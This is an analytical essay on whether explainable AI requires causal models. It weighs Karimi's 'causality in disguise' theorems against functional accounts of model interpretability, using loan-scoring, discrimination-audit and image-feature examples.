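Karimi argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", and that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the causal models that could resolve the disagreement. The paper lists six questions, two about the data, two about how a model works and two about individual decisions. According to its two theorems, someone who knows the true causal model can answer all six, and anyone with a different causal model will get at least one wrong.

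The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It also doesn't show that answering each question requires a causal model of the world. Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal to approximate, and accepts that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies.

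The opposing view is that we can describe a model without knowing what causes what in the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define a feature as functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output of f. This definition doesn't involve a causal graph or even a dataset. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that a model can be interpretable without having a causal interpretation. If a lender's scoring rule adds 20 points for owning a home, anyone can understand the rule without knowing whether owning a home makes people more likely to repay.

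Karimi could reply that a program is also a causal system, and the paper does treat a network's layers as variables in a causal model. This reply fits Woodward's account of explanation. But Karimi would then be conceding the main point, because the causal model would be the program itself, which anyone who has the code already knows.

The essay on Breiman goes further and claims that we can learn about real causes "fairly reliably" without a model of the data, by measuring a variable's importance across many good predictive models. The beach example gives a reason to doubt this, because if temperature is missing from the table, every good model will rely on ice cream sales.

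The opposing view is right when the features are the model's own inputs and the question is how the output responds to them. A loan applicant can enter an income of $52,000 and see what the model outputs. But if the applicant asks how to get the loan, Karimi is right. Taking a better-paid job might also reset the entry for years with the current employer, and the model contains no information about that.

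The same distinction matters for discrimination, because an auditor who examined only the function would miss indirect effects. In a program without a gender column, gender is functionally irrelevant, but it can still affect the prediction through occupation, much as sex did through savings in the LEWIS simulation.

Some features, like a striped wing or fluid around a lung, aren't inputs to the model. To answer questions about how they affect its predictions, an auditor needs to know the model's function, how the feature changes the pixels and, for a total effect, how it changes the other features. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing what causes pneumonia, though preventing the disease would.
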